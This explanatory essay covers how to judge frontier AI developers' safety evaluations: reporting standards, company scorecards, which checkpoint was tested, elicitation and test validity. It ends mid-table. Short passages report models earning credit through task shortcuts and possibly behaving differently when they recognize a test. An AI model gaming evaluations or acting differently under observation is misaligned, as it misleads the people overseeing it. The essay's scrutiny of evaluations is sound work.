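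In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety work, examined the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. His main complaint was that the scores often looked high and the companies usually did not explain why such scores indicated safety.

OpenAI's model o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in its report, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturated, meaning nearly too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI still placed the model just short of its High threshold without explaining how it had decided. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly pointed out that the model was weaker than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic believed that Opus 4 might be dangerous,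 so Sonnet 4 could be weaker and still be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies elicited their models' abilities poorly and published too little for outsiders to tell how poorly. But he thought Google DeepMind's scores on cyberattack tests were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right, though the company did not say what score would have changed that conclusion.

A reporting standard published the same year makes such criticism more systematic. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits. The criteria fall into six groups:

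- **Relevance:** which danger the test concerns, what result would rule it in or out, and a sample question.
- **Construction:** the number and type of questions, and how the testers graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how the testers brought out the model's ability.
- **Performance:** average scores, margins of error and the number of runs.
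- **Comparison:** how human experts did, or why a human comparison would not help.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have falsified it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any serious disagreement among them.

Anyone reading a report can use these criteria as a checklist. A report earns partial credit on a criterion for including the minimum and full credit for also including most of the further detail. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could score well by thoroughly describing a bad test.

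*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full for at least one evaluation. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating concretely what would have falsified the conclusion. All three companies had published their reports before the standard existed.

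An omission in a safety report can change what a reader believes. In the o3 report, OpenAI gave the model a virology test in which it had to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio, the biosecurity group that developed the test, required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version probably hid a real improvement.

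In the other example, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should. Even so, readers who see the expert scores are likely to ask why such a model counts as low-risk, which they would have much less reason to ask from the original chart alone.

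### Why length is a poor guide

A long safety report can contain very little about the claim that matters. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described one set of network attack challenges as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. For three related simulated networks, it reported only that the model did "generally" better than a predecessor that had passed two of them. The report doesn't show whether Opus 4 passed all three.

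Quality also varies within a single document. Reed and colleagues judged that the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and 8 of 22 for another. Quality varies between documents from the same company too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored four Google DeepMind documents on how well they explained the context of their evaluations, and the scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2.

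Some short passages in the 2026 cards matter more than their length suggests. The most important part of the GPT-5.3-Codex card is arguably the note in which OpenAI gave its narrow reading of its own safeguard requirement. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average use, because it built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. Without that warning, a reader could badly misjudge the whole table of results.

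### Reading a 2026 card

One claim that illustrates the procedure comes from OpenAI's August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol avoids disallowed content about as well as the previous ChatGPT model, with exceptions that include gore.

An update to a safety report describes a particular version of the model, so the reader should compare the update's publication date with the day that version reached users, not with the model's original release date.

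OpenAI claims only that the new model does about as well as the old one, and supports this with a table comparing the two on difficult prompts. The table fits the claim, but it cannot show that either model is safe enough.

**Reasoning.** OpenAI explains that "comparably" means there was no statistically significant difference. That is a clear definition, but how much it tells the reader depends on the size of the test. Suppose the old model gives a disallowed answer to 10% of prompts and the new one to 13%. With 200 prompts per model and independent answers, the standard error of the difference is

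√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The test would miss this increase about five times in six. With 2,000 prompts per model, it would detect the increase about 85% of the time. The reader therefore needs to know the number of prompts in each category before taking comfort from the word "comparably".

A significant difference between the old and new models would have changed the conclusion. OpenAI names categories where it found one, so the comparison could produce an unwelcome result. The next thing to check is which model did better in those categories and, if it was the old one, what OpenAI did about it.

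OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test questions change. A reader who compares scores across cards could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

Readers should also compare the card with outside reports on the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test with harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology questions. The model answered 99% of the harmless questions correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's claim is consistent with these results, since a model can match its predecessor and still answer too many dangerous questions, but the results show how little the claim establishes about biology. SecureBio notes that the best models combine built-in safeguards with others in the surrounding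 system, so part of the gap may depend on which safeguards were active.

### Whether the 2026 cards are better

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex cautiously classifies the model as High in cybersecurity, which partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint. A developer that assumes its model is dangerous no longer has to argue that high scores are reassuring, but it does need different evidence to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI also admitted in the card that it lacked a robust test of long-range autonomy. This did not strengthen its conclusion, but it let readers see exactly where the evidence was weak.

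Outside reports also provide some of the comparisons that were missing in 2025. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that the model exceeded every expert human score on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, credits Anthropic with strong elicitation and OpenAI with a broad range of tests. But its reviewers still asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds. Without them, a developer can hardly state what result would have changed its conclusion. The index also reports that xAI's evaluations included no data on whether its models could do AI research.

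Basic test settings are often missing as well. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the publisher left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them.

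When more than one organization had published a result for the same model and test, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. Most of these are ordinary capability tests, and the figures may be different for safety tests.

Reports also tend to leave out the circumstances of the testing. *Audit Cards* examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside testers, and scored each on nine items, including its assumptions, its limitations and who did the testing. The average score was 0.86 out of 2. Reports scored lowest on explaining what access and resources the testers had (0.35) and how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). The 20 reports predate the 2026 cards, so they are only a baseline.

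Staufer and colleagues rated only how thoroughly each report described these matters. A developer that said nobody had reviewed its work, and explained why, would receive full marks for that item. This is the right rule for measuring candor, but the score does not measure how good the testing was.

### Scorecards that grade companies

Few people have time to check every system card, so several groups publish scores for whole companies. Three of the best-known groups use quite different methods.

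Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They broke the text into 30 indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers independently gave each company a 0 or a 1 on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

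The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, graded nine companies in July 2026. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and answers to their own questionnaire. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, without fixed weights for the 37 indicators. Each company's overall grade is the average across the six areas.

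*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Most of these concern matters other than dangerous capabilities, such as training data, computing power, energy use and the effects of a model after release. The researchers asked companies to prepare their own reports and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

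| Scorecard | Subject | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 53% | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices | No average given | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |
| Wan and colleagues | Public disclosure | 40 out of 100 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 each |

The rankings differ because they measure different things. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments and second on safety practices, but it now ranks second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has covered in every edition. IBM's score of 95 is the highest in that index's history, yet METR's comparison does not list IBM among the companies with a published safety framework. A buyer who wants to know where the training data came from may be right to prefer IBM, but its score is little evidence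 of how it would handle a dangerous model.

### How a score can rise while safety stays the same

A company improves its disclosure score by publishing more. Suppose a company takes 24 of the 30 steps on a scorecard but has published evidence of only 12, so it scores 40%. A rival that takes only 15 steps but documents all of them scores 50% and ranks higher. If the first company then publishes evidence of its other 12 steps, its score doubles to 80%, although it has done nothing new to make its models safe.

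The transparency index's average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these disclosures. Some companies gained credit by clarifying that they used no human labor to create their training data. This was useful to know, but they may not have changed their practices.

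The fall to 40 in 2025 is equally hard to interpret as a change in safety. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously published. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers had also changed the indicators for the first time since 2023. Part of the fall may therefore come from a harder test. Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored considerably higher when they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers on them, so the score partly measures how much staff time a company gives to the index.

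Five major developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. English hospitals showed a similar pattern when they had to meet a fixed target.

Companies can also earn points without effort. On the White House scorecard, the highest average score was 92.2%, for marking sound and images as AI-generated. Many companies received these points because they made no models that produce sound or images. All 16 companies received a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium.

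A low score can also be misleading, because a company may do more than it discloses. Companies averaged 17% on the security of model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of the 11 may have had good security but prudently kept quiet, since details could help an intruder. But at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security indicators, which suggests that others could say more without much risk. The scores show that outsiders had no evidence that most signatories had kept this promise, but they don't show whether those companies had broken it.

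Experts who assign grades can avoid some of these problems. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can ignore an empty document, and they can lower a grade when a company's conduct contradicts its policy. But they depend on most of the same evidence. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. A developer might therefore get a good grade for a misleading but well-written report.

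Some of the institute's indicators are also only loosely related to safety. One records whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalizes companies that let customers download a model and add their own controls. This objection is partly fair for the grades on safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no full safety framework.

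Scorecards are most useful when read one indicator at a time. Wang and colleagues published a reason and a source for each of their 480 scores, and the Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers. Someone checking a safety report can use these records to find the relevant document quickly, then read it and ignore the grade.

### The case for disclosure anyway

Supporters of disclosure reply that publishing is valuable even if the developer's safety work stays the same. It lets outsiders find errors and lets other developers copy good tests or avoid bad ones. McCaslin and colleagues compare evaluation reports with medical trials, where reporting standards brought benefits. They also point to industries that made misleading safety claims because outsiders could not see the evidence. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying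 data about its painkiller Vioxx for years.

The cases in this section give the reply a good deal of support, because in each one the company would have faced less criticism if it had published less. Reed and colleagues could question o3's virology score because OpenAI had stated which version of the test it used. They could compare Gemini with human experts because Google DeepMind had published the model's scores. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on OpenAI's own account of how it had interpreted its framework.

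If critics punish a developer that reveals a weakness and overlook one that reveals nothing, developers will learn to publish less. Anyone who uses disclosures to judge companies should therefore treat a missing result as at least as serious as a disappointing one, unless the developer has a good reason for secrecy and an independent body has seen the material.

A substantive report also discloses details that a critic can check, such as the number of test runs, a sample question and the score that would have triggered stronger safeguards. A statement that the developer "takes biological risk seriously" can earn a point on a scorecard, but no outsider could show that it was false.

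## Checking which model was tested and under what conditions

Even a well-argued system card can describe a different system from the one customers use. Developers test one checkpoint, often while training continues, and then build a product around a later one. A reader therefore has to compare what was tested with what was released before relying on any score.

### From checkpoint to product

Training after the first safety tests can add abilities, teach the model to refuse more requests, or both. The developer then surrounds the checkpoint with other software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the main parts: retrieval systems that fetch outside documents, connections to tools, templates that structure the model's instructions, and guardrails that limit its output. Google (2026) lists safety filters and conditional instructions among its safeguards outside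 the model. The developer also decides how long the model can think, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

Any of these can change after release while the product keeps its name. Abraham and Bucknall report in *Silent Updates* (2026) that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while changing the model behind it through ten documented releases.

To check a release, record each condition below twice, once for the test and once for the product, and look for differences.

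| Condition | What to record | The test understates risk if | The test overstates risk if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Exact version and date | Later training added abilities | Later training made the model safer |
| System instructions | The standing text given to the model | Testers used cautious instructions that customers can remove | The product has cautious instructions that the test lacked |
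| Tools and retrieval | What the model could search, run or control | Users can connect tools that testers lacked | Testers had tools that the product blocks |
| Thinking time | Tokens per attempt and number of attempts | Users can spend more | Testers spent more than any plausible user would |
| Safeguards | Which refusals, filters and monitoring were active | The product lacks them, or attackers can get around them | Testers switched off safeguards that work in the product |
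| Point of access | The app, the developer's own interface or a cloud host | Testers used the most heavily filtered one | Testers used the least filtered one |

The same model can produce different test results depending on where testers access it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. A test through Azure could make the model look safer than it is for customers who use OpenAI's API.

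If testers use an early, weaker checkpoint with its filters switched off, their result may understate what the final model can do and overstate what an ordinary user could get from it. These errors don't cancel out, so the reader needs separate conclusions about the model's ability and its safeguards.

### How much of the table outsiders can complete

Outsiders often can't complete even the first row. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are product-line names. Customers can call a dated version, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not link its results to any dated version.

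Abraham and Bucknall looked for such links at nine companies that serve their own models. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested in a form that customers could call, and they counted this as a partial link. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final version, but it gives some dangerous-capability results as the highest score across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious when the aim is to detect danger, but readers can't tell from it how the released version scored.

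None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they were using was the one described in the safety report. Of the seven with a comparable chatbot, none disclosed which dated model version the chatbot used.

Whether an evaluator can confirm which version of a model was tested depends partly on the developer's choices. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a content hash, a code computed from its files that changes if the files do. An evaluator who records the code can check later whether the version is the same. A hash of the model would not cover filters or system instructions, but a frontier developer could log changes to those separately.

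Abraham and Bucknall relied on public documents and ordinary customer access. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. Their results show that outsiders can't confirm a match, but they are not evidence that any company swapped its model.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published results for two checkpoints of one model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

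AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, though the older checkpoint had never completed it. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release.

The doubling on "The Last Ones", from three successes in ten attempts to six, could still be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.37 by Fisher's exact test. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes in ten attempts for the improvement to be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

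A sample this small would also usually miss a real improvement. If the true success rate had risen from 30% to 60%, ten attempts per version would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. Detecting that improvement four times in five would take 40 to 50 attempts per version.

The second simulation strengthens the case for a real difference. AISI does not say how many times the older checkpoint attempted "Cooling Tower", but if it also made ten attempts, an exact test combining both simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07. That result is suggestive, and a cautious reader should assume the version mattered until someone runs more attempts.

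The choice of checkpoint also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so it looks equal to one Mythos checkpoint and weaker than the other. In its posts, AISI doesn't identify either checkpoint precisely or say which one Anthropic's customers received.

Other test conditions in the table could make the result understate or overstate the risk. AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made it easier to attack than a well-defended company's network.

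AISI used a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens for a separate set of shorter tasks so that it could compare models over time, and it says this limit understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. A low limit is fine for measuring a trend, but a developer should not use the result to argue that a model can't do something.

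### The Deep Think update

In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) promised a further risk assessment when a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had conducted additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

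A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the new model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind that update. Simon Willison, who writes about AI software, also thought the update was the public's first exposure to the 3.1 family.

The puzzle scores fit that reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so the new model alone accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points gained. Google's first reply may have been loosely true, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro. But the reply gave no reason why test results for the old model would still hold for the new one.

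Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model reached none of Google's capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. This is good evidence that the update was not especially dangerous. But the dispute depends on whether Google finished the tests before the update reached users on February 12, which the card does not specify.

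It is unclear whether Google broke its promise. The framework required an assessment but did not require Google to publish it at once, and let the company skip steps where an earlier assessment was still appropriate. The additional evaluations that Google mentioned may be the ones in the card. Outsiders can say that for a week people used a much stronger system with no published evaluation, while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor.

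Google had handled an earlier version of the mode differently, publishing the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) specifically for it. "Exceptional differences" from earlier models had triggered a safety review, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*.

Google's argument for not testing every version in full is that it sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so a model under the threshold should have room to improve before the next regular tests without reaching the critical level. But Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so it had no such room there. Google ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found it more capable than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. Deep Think mode did not improve its cyber ability, even with a lot of computation.

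In April, Google changed its rule for when a jump in a model's performance requires a new assessment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a jump requires one only if Google also believes it could materially undermine the case for the model's safety. The 2025 version gave that possibility as the reason for reassessing after a jump, not as an extra condition. The practical change may be small, because the old rule already had an exception for assessments that still applied. Still, outsiders can see a jump in a public score but can't tell whether Google believes it meets the new condition.

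### Time and access

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time staff and outside groups had for safety tests, and that some tests were run on earlier versions of models than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the tested and released versions were essentially the same. Both claims could be true, but an outsider would need a record of what changed between the versions to check the second.

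The length of access matters more as models work for longer. A model like GPT-5.3-Codex can make progress for tens of hours, so a group with only a few days could complete few attempts one after another. The group could run several at once if the developer provided enough computing power, so a report should give the computing budget along with the dates of access.

Evaluators' 2026 reports vary in how fully they describe the model tested and the test conditions. AISI's posts on Mythos Preview give the number of attempts and the token limits, but not the number of days or which of Anthropic's safeguards were active. SecureBio gave the month of its GPT-5.5 tests and the number of versions. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to complain about short access, but it could at least publish the start and end dates.

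The kind of access should suit the purpose of the test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, suggests that a version with limited safety training may help testers find a model's underlying abilities. For attempts to break the safeguards, it suggests a version with representative safeguards. Someone repeating a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model, along with the original instructions and scoring rules.

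Outsiders could wait for the release and test the final product as customers, but contracts may prohibit this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be applied to it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing uses. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who test in good faith.

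### Results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research group FAR.AI, argues that either kind of result can mislead on its own.

Suppose two models each give useful help with 5% of dangerous requests when their safeguards are on. With the safeguards off, the first helps with 8% and the second with 80%. The first model has little dangerous ability even without safeguards, while the second is safe only as long as its safeguards work and nobody steals its weights. A model card that gave only the 5% figure would make the two look equally safe, and one that gave only the result without safeguards would make the second look far more dangerous in ordinary use than it is.

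Results with and without safeguards also support different claims. A developer that says its model is below a capability threshold should cite the result without safeguards, because a model may still be able to do a task it refuses. If the developer says its safeguards are sufficient, it should cite tests in which people tried to get past the safeguards customers encounter.

The position paper finds that companies rarely test models both with and without safeguards, and often report results too vaguely to inform policy. Giving outsiders the version without safeguards creates a security risk, and publishing detailed results could show attackers which models are worth the effort. The paper proposes requiring developers to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. The public could then get a summary of the gap between the two, which would leave some readers dependent on officials'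 judgment but would be much better than a single number.

### When an early checkpoint is good enough

A three-week test that must end before release cannot use a version finished three days before release. Early testing can also do more for safety, since the developer still has time to fix what the testers find. If only tests of the final version counted, evaluators would have to test in the last few days before release or after it. Testing an early checkpoint is therefore a reasonable compromise, provided the developer shows why the result still applies to the released version.

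The developer should first disclose what changed and say whether the changes involved training, tools, thinking time or safeguards. Describing them only as "minor improvements" is not enough. Eight of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study kept public release notes, but only two explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety.

The developer should also rerun the most important tests on the final version, particularly those where the early checkpoint came close to a threshold. A rerun can be much smaller than the original evaluation. Under its 2026 framework, Google similarly checks later checkpoints for large changes and may run lighter versions of its danger tests.

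Finally, the developer should decide in advance which changes void the earlier result. Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, a large shift in ability or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a smaller measurable drift would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system instruction would require a public log entry. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

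Such a rule should not require statistical significance. In the Mythos example, a rule could require a full retest whenever the final version succeeded at least three more times out of ten than the early one. If the true success rate had doubled from 30% to 60%, this rule would catch the change about 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a significance test. If the rate were still 30%, it would trigger an unnecessary retest about 11% of the time. That is probably a good trade for a dangerous ability, because a false alarm only uses some testing time, while a missed jump could lead to the public release of an unexamined model.

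To stop developers from tuning the final version to the reruns, Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they accept that this would only reduce the problem.

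## Checking whether the evaluation could have been failed

Even if a developer tests the right model and reports every score accurately, a result is almost no evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have got the same one. For every result a developer offers as reassurance, a judge should therefore ask how likely that result would have been if the model were dangerous.

### What a pass is worth

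Suppose a judge starts out 70% confident that a model is safe. The model then passes a test that 95% of safe models and 90% of unsafe models pass. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence should now be

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.665 / 0.935 ≈ 0.71.

The pass has added one percentage point. If 90% of safe models and only 20% of unsafe models pass, the same calculation gives

0.70 × 0.90 / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91.

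Safe models do slightly worse on the harder test than on the easy one, but passing it is much stronger evidence that a model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of safe models' pass rate to unsafe models' pass rate, which is about 1.06 for the easy test and 4.5 for the harder one. Failing the harder test is also more informative, since it would lower the judge's confidence that the model is safe to 23%, compared with 54% for the easy test.

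A developer can get some idea of how often unsafe models pass a test by running it on a model that ought to fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes versions of the model without harmlessness training, which should easily fail a good refusal test. For a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer can recruit people who have that knowledge to take it. If they also score low, a low score from the model does not show that it lacks the knowledge.

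A judge without access to such checks can at least ask whether any current model fails the test. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. On three sets, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. A high score on one of these three hardly distinguishes a current model from its rivals, though the sets may still identify weaker models.

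### Choosing tests after seeing the results

A developer can make weak evidence look strong by running many tests and publishing the ones that went well. Suppose an unsafe model passes any given test with probability 0.3, and the results are independent. If the developer fixes three tests in advance, the model passes all three with probability

0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%.

If the developer runs ten tests and needs only three passes to publish, it falls short only when the model passes none, one or two:

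- none: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028
- one: 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.121
- two: 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.233

There are 10 ways to pick one test out of ten and 45 ways to pick two, which is where the 10 and the 45 come from. The three probabilities add up to about 0.38, so the developer gets its three passes about 62% of the time. Readers see the same three results in either case.

To see how much this matters, suppose that safe models pass each test with probability 0.9 and that the judge again starts at 70%.

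| What the developer published | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Judge's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on three tests fixed in advance | 0.73 | 0.027 | 98% |
| Three passes picked from ten tests | Almost 1 | 0.62 | 79% |

Real tests overlap, so their results are rarely independent. If ten tests always gave the same result, an unsafe model would pass all of them 30% of the time, and the developer would gain nothing by running ten instead of one. But three passes would then be no stronger evidence of safety than one.

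Advance registration keeps a developer from gaining an advantage by choosing which results to report. Before the first run, the developer gives an outside body a list of the tests, the model version, the tools and number of attempts, the scoring rule, and the result that would count as failure. Afterwards, it accounts for every test on the list. In the example, an unsafe model would pass about three of the ten tests and a safe one about nine, so anyone who saw all ten results could usually tell them apart. The list can stay confidential if publishing it would help someone cheat or cause harm.

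Registration has two weaknesses. A developer could run ten tests on an earlier checkpoint and register only the three that went well, so the outside body also needs a log of earlier runs. And registration doesn't make a test harder, so a developer could still register one that every model passes.

The choice of which score to count can also make an evaluation harder to pass. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted the highest dangerous-capability score from several versions of the model. This makes a low result more convincing, because a high score from any of those versions would have counted.

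### Weak elicitation

Better elicitation can more than double a score. In one test, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make a piece of AI software run faster. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. The model therefore appeared capable of less than a working day's work with the standard scaffold and more than a working week's with the experimental one.

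A small computing budget can also lower a model's score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) cites AISI tests in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI recommends describing it as performance under that budget, not as the most the model can do.

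Testers can also miss a dangerous capability by allowing too few attempts. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts will show no success in 95% of single-attempt tests. With 30 independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). A single-attempt test therefore understates the risk if an attacker can make 30 attempts.

OpenAI asks evaluators to choose a setup that fits their claim. To estimate what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible setup. To compare models, they should give every model the same tasks, budget and scoring. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack a realistic opponent could.

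A high score can overstate a model's ability if the model found a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed successes that depended on such shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The correction was reasonable, but it made the model look less dangerous, so readers need to know which successes the reviewers removed and why.

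Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

### Tests that stand in poorly for the danger

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It is especially hard to establish in biology. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice build a real weapon, so developers use substitutes such as exam questions, computer tasks and written laboratory plans.

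*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research group Epoch AI, says that these substitutes arguably leave out important physical obstacles to making a weapon. It concludes that they do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the tests reveal so little. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in adopting stronger safeguards, since the tests made the danger plausible. Settling the matter would probably require studies of people doing physical laboratory work.

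An imperfect substitute test can still rule out a danger if it measures something a weapon-maker needs. A model that fails basic virology questions is unlikely to be much help with a virus. Once a model answers them well, the test can no longer rule out the danger, but it does not show that the model is dangerous either. Anthropic ran into this problem with a set of "creative biology" questions written by SecureBio. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions, and Opus 4.6 scored about 60% on the test. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear what score should count as passing and did not treat the result as strong evidence in either direction.

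A trial with human participants came closer to the danger. People used Opus 4.6 to write virology protocols, and experts counted the critical errors. Anthropic's rule-out level was an average of 1.8 errors, so a model whose users made more than that was not good enough to cross the threshold. The average was 6.6, which looks like a comfortable margin. However, Anthropic gave the groups in its successive trials different amounts of time:

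| Model | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
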